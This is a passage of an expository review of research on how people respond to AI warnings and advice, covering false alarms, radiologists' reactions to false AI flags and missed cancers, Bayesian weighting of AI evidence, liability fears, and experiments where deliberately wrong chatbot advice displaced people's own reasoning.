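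This figure is approximate. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis more rigorously for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using 12 studies, compared with the 16 they counted in the original. They estimated the crossover at 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.39 to 0.72.

Reliability in these studies also means the share of all cases the aid gets right, including those it correctly leaves unflagged. When problems are rare, this is a poor measure of how accurate the flags are. The first invoice assistant is about 95% reliable by this measure, although 86% of its flags are wrong. An assistant that never flagged anything would be 99% reliable.

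Rein and colleagues ran into this problem with software that predicts when two aircraft will come too close. The software scored above the whole range for the crossover when they gave it credit for all the safe pairs it didn't flag, and below the range when they gave it none. They found no reliable relationship between precision and how much an aid helped, so designers can't use the 0.70 rule to decide how many false flags are too many.

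### Did people overweight the poorest aid?

Even an aid that helps may help much less than it could. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) measured this gap by comparing people's results with seven ways of combining a person's judgment with an aid's. Participants judged whether orange or blue dots were more common in each image.

The best of the seven methods weights each judgment in proportion to how well its source can tell the two colours apart. It requires the aid to report how strong its evidence is. A much cruder method accepts any answer that the person and the aid agree on, and flips a coin when they disagree. The table shows how each would work for someone who is right 75% of the time without the aid and whose errors are independent of the aid's.

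| Aid's accuracy | Flipping a coin when they disagree | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67.5% | 76% |
| 85% | 80% | 89% |
| 96% | 85.5% | 97% |

People's results with an aid that was right 93% of the time came closest to the two least efficient of the seven methods. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2021) then tested aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The 85% and 96% aids improved people's performance, but by far less than they could have, and the 60% aid didn't improve it at all.

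However, a 60% aid can help very little. In the table, even perfect use of it adds only about one point, while flipping a coin to settle every disagreement with it subtracts more than seven. Participants came close to the best possible result with the 60% aid because they gave it little weight. They also gave too little weight to the good aids, which made their results with those aids worse than they could have been.

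So people didn't noticeably overweight the poorest aid. This doesn't contradict the card experiments, in which people overreacted to evidence this weak. The formula from those experiments predicts that someone with no other evidence would treat a 60% signal as a 61% signal, and a test of overall accuracy could easily miss such a small difference.

Two other studies found more use of poor aids. In Wiczorek and Meyer's 2019 experiment, 80 students judged the lengths of bars with an aid that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. The researchers designed the task so that people on their own would be more accurate than the 70% aid but less accurate than the 90% aid. Feedback after each decision increased people's use of the better aid but didn't reduce their use of the poorer one. Wiczorek and Meyer call this reliance on the poorer aid misuse, though a 70% aid still deserves some weight if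 its errors differ from the person's.

*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* provides clearer evidence of overweighting, because any response to a warning that carries no information gives it too much weight. Participants partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but they kept responding to non-valid ones until the end of the experiment. They found these warnings especially hard to ignore when the display combined them with the information they were judging.

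### Drivers who ignored good warnings too

People can also stop using warnings that are right most of the time. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed 48 licensed drivers short dashcam videos and asked them to press a key as soon as they saw a hazard. Half the videos contained a hazard, and beeps sounded in half the videos. For one group, beeps or silence correctly indicated whether a video contained a hazard 80% of the time, which gives the beeps a likelihood ratio of 4. For the other group, this figure was 50%, so the beeps carried no information.

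Neither group spotted hazards faster or more accurately with the beeps than without them. The 50% group lost nothing by this, but the 80% group failed to use a signal that quadrupled the odds of a hazard. The beeps did make people faster in an earlier experiment with 46 drivers, where every video contained a hazard and the beeps were never false.

The drivers may not have needed much help, since they were already right about 93% of the time. False beeps sped up their answers on videos without a hazard, so the drivers weren't completely ignoring the beeps. A distracted driver on a real road might benefit more.

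Song and Wolfe suggest that the number of false alarms may matter as well as the proportion of alarms that are false. Even the 80% group heard at least 20 false beeps in one session, whereas some driving-simulator studies with more favourable results had eight or fewer. Drivers are more forgiving of false alarms when they can see what triggered them. If a car beeps at a pedestrian who then stays on the pavement, the driver may think the warning was unnecessary but still trust the system.

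### Learning from feedback

Most people in these experiments had an unusually good chance to learn how accurate their warnings were. Manzey and colleagues' participants practised on 100 containers and heard a buzzer after every wrong decision. Song and Wolfe told drivers after each video whether they had been right. Schuler also ran an experiment in which people used feedback on each trial to adjust to the alarms, and they gradually moved closer to the best strategy. In a further study, people who knew the alarm's accuracy from the start adjusted slightly faster.

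Someone who sees a rare flag once can't learn this way, and neither can someone who sees many flags but never hears the outcomes. For example, a bank employee who blocks suspicious payments and passes the cases to another team could see thousands of flags without finding out which were right.

Even with feedback, learning is slow when most flags are false. If a clerk checks five flags from the first invoice assistant, there is a 47% chance that all five invoices are honest. She could easily conclude that the flags are worthless, although they are strong evidence. After 20 flags, the chance of finding no fraud is about 5% with the first assistant and 79% with the second, so by then she could usually tell them apart. But if she stops checking after five, she won't get the feedback that would correct her.

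### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue occurs when people get so many alarms that they respond slowly, switch them off or stop noticing them. This is the opposite failure to giving weak warnings too much weight. Radiologists also complain about false AI alerts.

Ignoring alarms is not always a mistake. A clerk is right to ignore the second assistant's flags, because checking them costs more than it saves. But if a tired clerk checks only a random half of the first assistant's flags, the company saves $5,750 on checks and loses another $40,000 to fraud.

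Mixing more reliable warnings with less reliable ones can cause both failures at once. Suppose the company runs both assistants and shows all their flags in the same red banner. A clerk would learn from experience that only about 2.5% of the banners are correct. She would then underrate the first assistant's flags, which are right 14% of the time, and overrate the second's, which are right 1.2% of the time.

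## Do false AI flags mislead radiologists?

Radiology provides some of the most detailed evidence on how experts respond to false flags, but the results conflict. In several experiments, radiologists made more mistakes after a false flag than when they worked without AI. In a 2026 experiment with a real mammography system, they made fewer. The studies are more consistent in finding that when an AI misses a cancer, radiologists become more likely to miss it too.

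### False flags on chest X-rays

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. Half the patients had lung cancer. For each X-ray, the radiologist decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

In the first session the radiologists worked alone. In the other three they saw "Abnormal" or "Normal" on each image, supposedly from a different AI program in each session. One of the researchers, not an AI, had chosen the labels and made 12 of them wrong, marking eight healthy patients as abnormal and four patients with cancer as normal.

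| Session | Ordered a CT for the eight healthy patients | Missed the four cancers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI result kept in the patient's file | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| AI result deleted afterwards | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI result kept, with a box around the suspicious area | 80.5% | 20.7% |

These figures come from only five radiologists at one hospital. The researchers excluded a sixth, who had guessed that they might be studying his or her behaviour. Each figure in the middle column is therefore based on about 40 readings, and the true value of the first could be anywhere from 19% to 82%. The increase in the session with boxes narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The session without AI always came first, so the order may have affected the results.

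The increases are large, but the experiment can't show that the radiologists gave the flags too much weight. The labels flagged 41 of the 45 cancers and eight of the 45 healthy patients, so a flag was right 84% of the time and had a likelihood ratio of about 5. The researchers had also told the radiologists, truthfully, that each program scored above 0.85 on a common measure of accuracy where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

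Suppose a radiologist orders a CT whenever she thinks cancer is more than 20% likely. Working alone, she would not scan a patient whose risk she puts at 10%. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 5 should raise her estimate to 36%, so she should order the scan. If the flag is one of the eight false ones, she has made a mistake she would not have made alone, even though she weighed the evidence correctly. Anyone who follows a good but imperfect system will do worse on the cases it gets wrong. To find out whether she relies on it too much, researchers also have to count the cases where it helped. Bernstein and colleagues found that radiologists were more accurate with AI when its label was correct.

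### Wrong ratings on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked a larger group of 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
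|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An AI-suggested rating that is too high is the closest thing here to a false flag. Inexperienced radiologists followed these suggestions the most, with an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced and 1.2 for very experienced radiologists. They also gave the AI's accuracy a median score of nine out of ten and their own skill two out of ten, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*.

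The drops in the table are hard to interpret because nobody rated the mammograms without AI. If the 12 with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest, the radiologists would have done worse on them anyway. Ten correct suggestions in a row may also have led the radiologists to trust the system just before it began to make mistakes.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with and without AI. The researchers shifted 30% of a real AI's ratings by one category. The radiologists followed the altered rating in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before judging the image, and in 33.9% when they saw it afterwards. The rates fell to about 17 or 18% when a heatmap showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI. But the readings with heatmaps came last, so practice may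 explain some of the improvement.

In both mammography studies, the least experienced readers were the easiest to mislead. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found the same with brain scans. Inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without false flags, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Among moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 19. The experiment had only nine readers, so one expert who was unusually resistant to false flags could make a big difference.

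### A real system's false flags

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used real errors made by a commercial AI system. Ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read them again with the AI's prompts on the images, while cameras tracked their eyes.

The researchers had filled the test set with the system's mistakes:

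| | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 26 | 14 |
| No cancer | 6 | 14 |

For the 14 healthy women whom the AI falsely flagged, the readers' median specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, so the false flags evidently didn't lead these readers to raise more false alarms. For the 14 cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%.

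AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of the healthy cases. The AI put three prompts on the mammogram, two with a suspicion score of 35% and one with a score of 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when they worked alone, but only two did when they had the AI's prompts.

### Why the results differ

One difference is where the errors came from. Bernstein and colleagues chose which healthy patients to mislabel, and in two of their three AI sessions the radiologist saw only the word "Abnormal", with no box showing where to look. A false flag from a real AI is usually a response to something in the image, such as a harmless shadow, which an experienced reader can inspect and dismiss. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists in that study still ordered CTs for about 80% of the falsely flagged patients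 when they did see a box.

Case difficulty probably matters too. Even without AI, the readers in Taib and colleagues' study got about 79% of the falsely flagged cases wrong, compared with 51% in the chest X-ray experiment. If nearly everyone already finds an image suspicious, a false flag can't add many errors.

The suspicion scores are perhaps the most interesting possibility. The chest X-ray labels didn't show degrees of suspicion, but the mammography system marked every region that scored at least 10 out of 100 and displayed the score. A radiologist who has noticed a shadow and then sees that the AI scored it at 10 may reasonably become less worried.

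A low-scoring prompt can be evidence against cancer, even though the software displays it as a warning. Suppose prompts with scores below 40 appear on 10% of mammograms with cancer and 30% of those without. The likelihood ratio is then one third, so a radiologist who knows these rates and sees only a low-scoring prompt should lower her estimate of the probability of cancer.

Most readers don't have those figures, and Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, warns them not to read a score as a probability. If the scores were probabilities, a 35 would be alarming, since screening finds cancer in well under 1% of women. The readers who relaxed at a 35 may simply have thought the number was low.

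Other evidence on scores is mixed. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten trainee radiologists changed 9.7% of their ratings after seeing an AI's output. They raised ratings more often than they lowered them, especially when the AI's level of suspicion was medium or high, which fits the idea that readers pay attention to the level. But in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed 94 radiographers and students a heatmap and a percentage confidence from an AI that was right about only 12 of 21 sets of bone X-rays. This output did not improve accuracy where the AI was wrong, so a percentage doesn't reliably protect people from a bad diagnosis.

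Taib and colleagues' results, higher specificity and lower sensitivity, could also have arisen because the readers became less willing to call anything suspicious in the second round. The study had no group that read the mammograms twice without AI, which would have revealed such a shift. The eye-tracking gives some reason to doubt this explanation. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as saying that the readers' visual search changed only when the AI was wrong.

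### Cancers that the AI misses

The studies largely agree about missed cancers. Bernstein and colleagues' radiologists missed four cancers 2.7% of the time when working alone, and between 20.7% and 33.0% of the time when the cancers were labelled normal. Bernstein and colleagues also describe an older study of mammography software by Alberdi and colleagues, in which 46% of readers without the software recognised the cancers it had missed, compared with 21% with it. Taib and colleagues' drop from 71% to 39% fits the same pattern.

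A missing flag may change where people look. In Taib and colleagues' study, readers made 0.44 fixations per second on the cancers the AI missed when they used it, down from 0.47 without it. This change is small compared with the 32-point drop in sensitivity, so the readers probably also looked at some of these cancers and judged them harmless.

The same change in attention can be useful. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists using AI spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately. Searching less outside the marked areas saves effort when the AI has marked the right place, but radiologists may miss a cancer that is somewhere else.

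Taib and colleagues' test set also made a missing prompt a much less reliable sign of a normal mammogram than it is in a clinic. The AI was right about only 32 of the 60 mammograms, because the researchers had deliberately collected its errors. In ordinary screening, almost nobody has cancer and an image without a prompt is nearly always normal, so it is reasonable for radiologists to relax a little when they see no prompt. The experiment shows the harm this can do in the rare cases where the AI is wrong.

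### Too little weight, and the same clue counted twice

Experiments built around an AI's mistakes can make radiologists seem to trust AI too much. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) instead gave radiologists a good AI's predictions without selecting for mistakes, and compared the radiologists' responses with Bayes' rule. They concluded that radiologists give AI too little weight.

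The experiment involved 227 professional radiologists and the records of 324 patients with possible chest conditions. The radiologists estimated the probability of each condition, sometimes with the AI's probabilities on screen and sometimes without. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists.

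By that measure, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their assessments on average, but seeing the patient's clinical history did. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, re-analysed the public data across 15 diagnostic questions and found accuracy of 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it.

Agarwal and colleagues explain the missing benefit with a distorted form of Bayes' rule, much like the one fitted to the age experiment:

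**log final odds = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction + d × log odds from the radiologist's own reading**

A perfect reasoner has b and d both equal to 1. If b is smaller than d, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight relative to her own reading, which the researchers call automation neglect. They call the opposite case, where b is larger than d, automation bias. Most medical papers use "automation bias" more broadly, for any tendency to follow an AI when it is wrong.

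The second mistake is to count the same clue twice. The radiologist and the AI are looking at the same X-ray, so, as with the photographs in the age experiment, she should use the likelihood ratio for images that look like this one to her. Agarwal and colleagues call treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence "signal dependence neglect", and their best-fitting model includes both mistakes.

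Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of pneumonia at 40%. The AI then flags the image. Across all X-rays, its flags have a likelihood ratio of 4. But faint shadows like this one also set off the AI in many healthy patients. Among images with such shadows, it flags 80% of those with pneumonia and 60% of those without, a likelihood ratio of only 1.33. The flag should therefore raise the radiologist's estimate to just 47%.

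If she treats the flag as independent evidence, she multiplies her odds by 4 and ends up at 73%. If she also gives the AI half the weight she should (b = 0.5), she multiplies her odds by 2 and ends up at 57%.

The second column of the table shows a different image. In this one, the AI flagged something she had overlooked, and 4 is the right ratio for that flag.

| | AI reacted to the shadow she saw | AI reacted to something she overlooked |
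|---|---|---|
| Her belief before the flag | 40% | 40% |
| Correct belief after it | 47% | 73% |
| Automation neglect only | 43% | 57% |
| Signal dependence neglect only | 73% | 73% |
| Both mistakes | 57% | 57% |

With both mistakes, she estimates a 57% chance of pneumonia for both images, which is too high for the first and too low for the second. Suppose she treats for pneumonia whenever she thinks it more likely than not. On the first image, she would decide correctly without the AI but decides wrongly with it, even though she tends to underweight AI.

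With automation neglect alone, a radiologist would adjust her judgment in the right direction but too little, and Agarwal and colleagues prove that AI assistance would still improve her diagnoses. The harm comes from treating evidence she shares with the AI as new.

These two mistakes also help reconcile the studies. A radiologist who gives every flag half the weight it deserves is still swayed by false flags, so researchers who count errors after false flags will find some. Those errors don't show whether she trusts the AI too much or too little overall.

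The AI's predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was highly confident but made them worse when it was uncertain. They also improved the diagnoses of radiologists who were unsure and worsened those of radiologists who were confident. An uncertain prediction adds little to what a confident radiologist already knows, and if she adjusts her diagnosis toward it anyway, she may make it less accurate.

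Radiologists seem to benefit slightly more from AI when they know how accurate they are. Martin found that less accurate radiologists gained more from AI. Among equally accurate ones, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely also gained more, but a typical difference in how closely the two matched was associated with only about half a percentage point of extra improvement.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, because of these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, and only a minority to a radiologist who can see the AI's predictions. They find that many more cases would suit a radiologist working with AI if radiologists correctly combined its predictions with their own judgment.

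### Flags in daily practice

In hospitals, radiologists can get used to an AI system over several years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows 389 radiologists at a large academic health system after it introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The data cover 117,063 scans of patients whose doctors already suspected a clot.

When the AI flagged a clot, a bright orange alert appeared and the scan moved to the top of the queue. Radiologists rejected 30% of the flags in the first year but only 12% in the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or got into the habit of deferring to them. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which, because they know whether a radiologist agreed with the AI but usually not who was correct.

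The averages obscure large differences between radiologists. Even after five years, some rejected half of the flagged clots while others accepted nearly all of them. When the AI found no clot, radiologists agreed 97% of the time, but they would have reached most of those conclusions without it.

Large screening trials are more reassuring about AI support as a whole. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the Swedish MASAI trial of about 106,000 women. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the false flags that radiologists saw didn't lead to more false alarms overall. But the trial tested a new way of organising screening, which also cut the reading workload by 44%, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a single false flag on a reader.

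Sánchez judges that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weakly designed ones and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

### Acting on a flag to avoid blame

A radiologist may order another scan because she believes a flag, or because she fears the consequences of wrongly ignoring it. Suppose she normally orders one when she thinks a brain bleed is at least 2% likely. If missing a flagged bleed would be about twice as bad for her as missing an unflagged one, she will order a scan for a flagged case at about 1%. She would then order more scans after flags even if the flags didn't change her estimate of any patient's risk.

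Bernstein and colleagues found that radiologists were slightly more likely to follow a false AI flag when they thought the AI's result would stay in the patient's file. They ordered CTs for 86.0% of the falsely flagged patients in that case, and for 80.5% when they thought the result would be deleted. The researchers suspect that people are less willing to contradict an AI when its result is kept on record. The radiologists couldn't be sued over their decisions in the experiment, so the effect may be larger in a hospital.

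Mock-jury experiments with 1,334 adults in 2025 suggest that the fear is justified. Jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed if an AI had flagged it. They were more lenient when told that half of the AI's flags are wrong. A flag that is right half the time is still a good reason to look very carefully at a brain scan, but knowing the error rate makes it easier to see why a competent doctor might disagree with one.

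In a 2026 follow-up experiment, the share of mock jurors who found the radiologist liable fell from about 75% to 53% when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. Mock jurors don't hear weeks of testimony or deliberate over real damages, so these percentages are a poor forecast of actual verdicts. But they suggest that radiologists can reduce the blame for disagreeing with an AI by showing that they examined the scan carefully.

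Some radiologists worry about being misled by false AI flags. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely and had an AI tool for detecting brain bleeds.

| Statement | Radiologists who agreed |
|---|---|
| I trust the AI when it agrees with my interpretation | 50.8% |
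| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 3.1% |
| False alerts are infrequent enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
| Frequent false alerts make me second-guess my decisions | 30.8% |
| I feel legally vulnerable if I override the AI | 32.3% |
| I look less thoroughly when the AI labels a scan negative | 6.2% |

Only two of the 65 radiologists trusted the AI when it disagreed with them, but 20 second-guessed themselves after frequent false alerts and 21 felt exposed when they overrode it. So a flag can affect radiologists who say they don't believe it. Some also wrote that false flags led to unnecessary consultations.

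The last row is less certain than the others. Taib and colleagues' eye-tracking suggests that people search less when the AI fails to mark a cancer, and they may not realize it.

A few respondents said the AI's result sometimes arrived after they had finished their report, and one feared that it could "frame" them. If such a late flag turns out to be right, the file will make it look as if the radiologist ignored a warning that wasn't available when they wrote the report.

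## Does seeing an AI's view displace a person's own reasoning?

A clerk who puts the chance of fraud at 28% after seeing a flag from the first invoice assistant has given the flag too much weight, since the right figure is 14%. But even a correctly weighed flag can do harm if seeing it stops her from examining the invoice herself.

Suppose that when she reads invoices carefully, she notices something wrong with 80% of the fraudulent ones and 10% of the honest ones, and that her mistakes are independent of the assistant's. After a flag, reading the invoice would raise her estimate of the chance of fraud from 14% to 56% if she noticed something wrong, and lower it to about 3.5% if she didn't. If she skips the reading, her estimate stays at 14%, which is correct given the flag alone but far less informative than the estimate she could have reached by reading the invoice.

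Displacement means that a person searches, reasons or doubts less because they have seen an AI's view. Researchers can't observe reasoning directly, so they look for outward signs. People may search less, as the mammogram readers did when the AI had missed a cancer, offer fewer points of their own, or become less willing to say "I don't know".

Accuracy is a poor sign of whether people are still reasoning for themselves. In *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, Conner-Simons describes a study in which 67 people were 21% more accurate at spotting fake news when a chatbot helped them. They could have improved by thinking harder about each headline or by copying the chatbot.

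Letting a machine do some of the work is often harmless. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) distinguish cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator while still reasoning about the problem, from what they call cognitive surrender, adopting an AI's answer without evaluating it.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether AI advice reduces doubt. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some could get advice from a language model, which was nearly always wrong because the researchers had picked details that online text rarely mentions.

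In the first experiment, which had 314 participants, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult the AI declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people, using wrong answers the model had given earlier. This time, people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

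The other three experiments added money for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared beside every question, so people didn't have to ask for it.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
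| Third, paid for accuracy | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, paid for accuracy | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice shown unasked, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Advice shown unasked, paid for accuracy | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment helped only partly. In the third and fourth experiments, paid participants asked for advice on about 4.5 to 5 of the six questions, down from more than 5, and with AI available they got more answers right. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. When the advice appeared without their asking, paid participants got 14% of answers right and about 79% wrong, which works out to a loss of 39 cents over six questions, compared with no loss for declining all six.

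Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence only in the third experiment. Access to the AI raised it from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 among unpaid participants and from 37.7 to 73.5 among paid ones.

### Did people stop thinking, or just trust the AI?

Participants with everyday experience of chatbots had some reason to trust this one. They didn't know that its advice was usually wrong, and when Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to three leading chatbots, those chatbots often gave the right answer to each question except the hardest. This weakens the researchers' argument that, because so much of the advice was wrong, participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool.

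Paid participants gained as much for a right answer as they lost for a wrong one, so it made sense to answer whenever they thought they were more than 50% likely to be right. Those with AI were about 73% confident on average, so answering was reasonable given what they believed. Their mistake was to believe the AI, which may explain much of the fall in "I don't know" answers.

The AI also made people less likely to answer correctly. Across the unpaid groups, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%, a drop of about two thirds. People may have remembered the right detail but deferred to the AI, which would be overweighting, or they may never have tried to remember it, which would be displacement. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

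The researchers also counted blank answers and random typing as declining. An unpaid participant in a hurry might copy the AI's answer if there is one and otherwise leave a blank. Laziness probably can't explain the whole effect, since the effect was about as large among people who stood to lose money.

The bigger limit in applying these experiments to low-confidence warnings is that participants saw fluent answers rather than hedged warnings. A message that an invoice "may be worth a second look" gives the clerk less to copy and already expresses doubt. The experiments also didn't include an AI that was usually right, so we don't know whether "I don't know" responses would become as rare with a more accurate one.

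### Wrong answers and higher confidence

Shaw and Nave used puzzles that people can solve by reasoning, whereas few people could work out the colour of a cartoon turtle that way. The puzzles also have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

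Participants could consult a chatbot on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles and adopted about 80% of the wrong answers it gave them.

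That 80% probably exaggerates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were ones people are tempted to give anyway, and people without it got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who seemed to follow it would have made the same mistake alone. A fairer measure is the fall in correct answers, from 45.8% without the chatbot to 31.5% when it was wrong, which means people solved about 30% fewer puzzles.

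Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of what it told them was wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it weren't clearly less confident.

In another experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid half of the participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and told them after every puzzle whether they had solved it. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, 92% compared with 88%, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

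Payment had a smaller effect in the film experiments. The feedback may explain the difference, since people quickly learned from it that the chatbot made mistakes. It may also matter that someone who doubts an answer to a puzzle can check it by solving the puzzle.

### Better plans with fewer ideas of one's own

People can lose some of their own reasoning even when they are right to follow the AI. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), participants listed the steps for organising events such as a dinner party or a camping trip. Some of them saw a ChatGPT plan from which the researchers had secretly removed a few important steps.

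In the main test, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people would see the advice. Those who saw it wrote plans that included 55.5% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 43.5% for those who worked alone. But they included only 17.9% of the steps missing from the advice, while those who worked alone included 24.7%.

This is better evidence of displacement than the film questions or the puzzles, because it measures what people contributed themselves. People could miss a step just because they stopped looking once the plan seemed finished, even if they believed nothing false. The difference is modest, though, and a language model did the scoring. Someone planning a dinner party would still do better with the advice.

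The advice increased people's confidence in the AI. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that it also increased people's self-confidence, but the evidence for this is weaker. On average, self-confidence didn't differ between people who saw advice and those who didn't, and the advice seems to have raised it mainly among people who started out unsure. The effects didn't last either. When everyone planned a final event without advice, those who had seen advice earlier were about as confident in themselves as the rest.

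### When an AI's view prompts more thought

Sometimes an AI's opinion makes people look harder. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings, with help from an AI. Eleven saw the AI's opinion together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the AI's opinion and could change their diagnosis.

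For each finding, the radiologists could say they would ask a colleague for a second opinion. When they reported something the AI hadn't flagged, those who had seen the AI's view from the start wanted a second opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who had judged first. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. Disagreeing with the AI seems to have made them less confident and more inclined to seek other evidence. These rates are very uncertain because there were so few radiologists, and some never asked for a second opinion.

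Some radiologists also said the AI made them go back and check whether they could see what it had reacted to. Others complained of spending time searching for something that turned out not to be there. For them, a false flag had increased their own searching instead of displacing it.

An AI can also bring up points that people hadn't considered. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people seven documents about a fictional town whose water a company had polluted. Participants played a council member and wrote an essay on whether to accept the company's offer. Among people given 30 minutes, those who could use a chatbot only in the last third of that time wrote less one-sided essays than those who never had one, and made about as many arguments. The scores don't show whether the chatbot users thought of the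 opposing arguments themselves or got them from the chatbot.

### Committing to a judgment first

The usual remedy for displacement is to have people judge before they see the AI's view, so that they have to find some evidence of their own. *Thinking Twice* (2026) adds that people who have already answered may notice that the AI's answer conflicts with theirs, and think again.

In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, making a judgment before seeing the AI's opinion made radiologists less dependent on it. Those who judged first reported 65% of the findings the AI flagged, compared with 71% for those who saw its opinion from the start. The difference was clearest around 60% confidence, the point at which the AI put a red triangle next to a finding. Radiologists who saw the AI's opinion from the start reported 20% of findings just below that cut-off and 48% of those just above it. For those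 who judged first, the figures were 25% and 40%.

The AI's confidence differed by only a few points between these findings, so the triangle itself probably caused much of the jump. But for critical findings, the order made almost no difference to how often radiologists agreed with a flag. They may have examined those findings more carefully.

Judging first didn't make the radiologists more accurate overall. Those who judged first were right about 90% of findings, compared with 91% for the other group and 94% for the AI alone. On findings that experts rarely dispute, they did better than the other group when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) and slightly worse when it was right (94% compared with 96%).

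They had also become stubborn. After seeing the AI's opinion, they changed only about 5% of the diagnoses that disagreed with it, although it was more accurate than they were. They called its help useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group, and were much less likely to think it saved time. Both groups took about the same time per image, a little over three minutes on average, though 19 people are too few to rule out a real difference.

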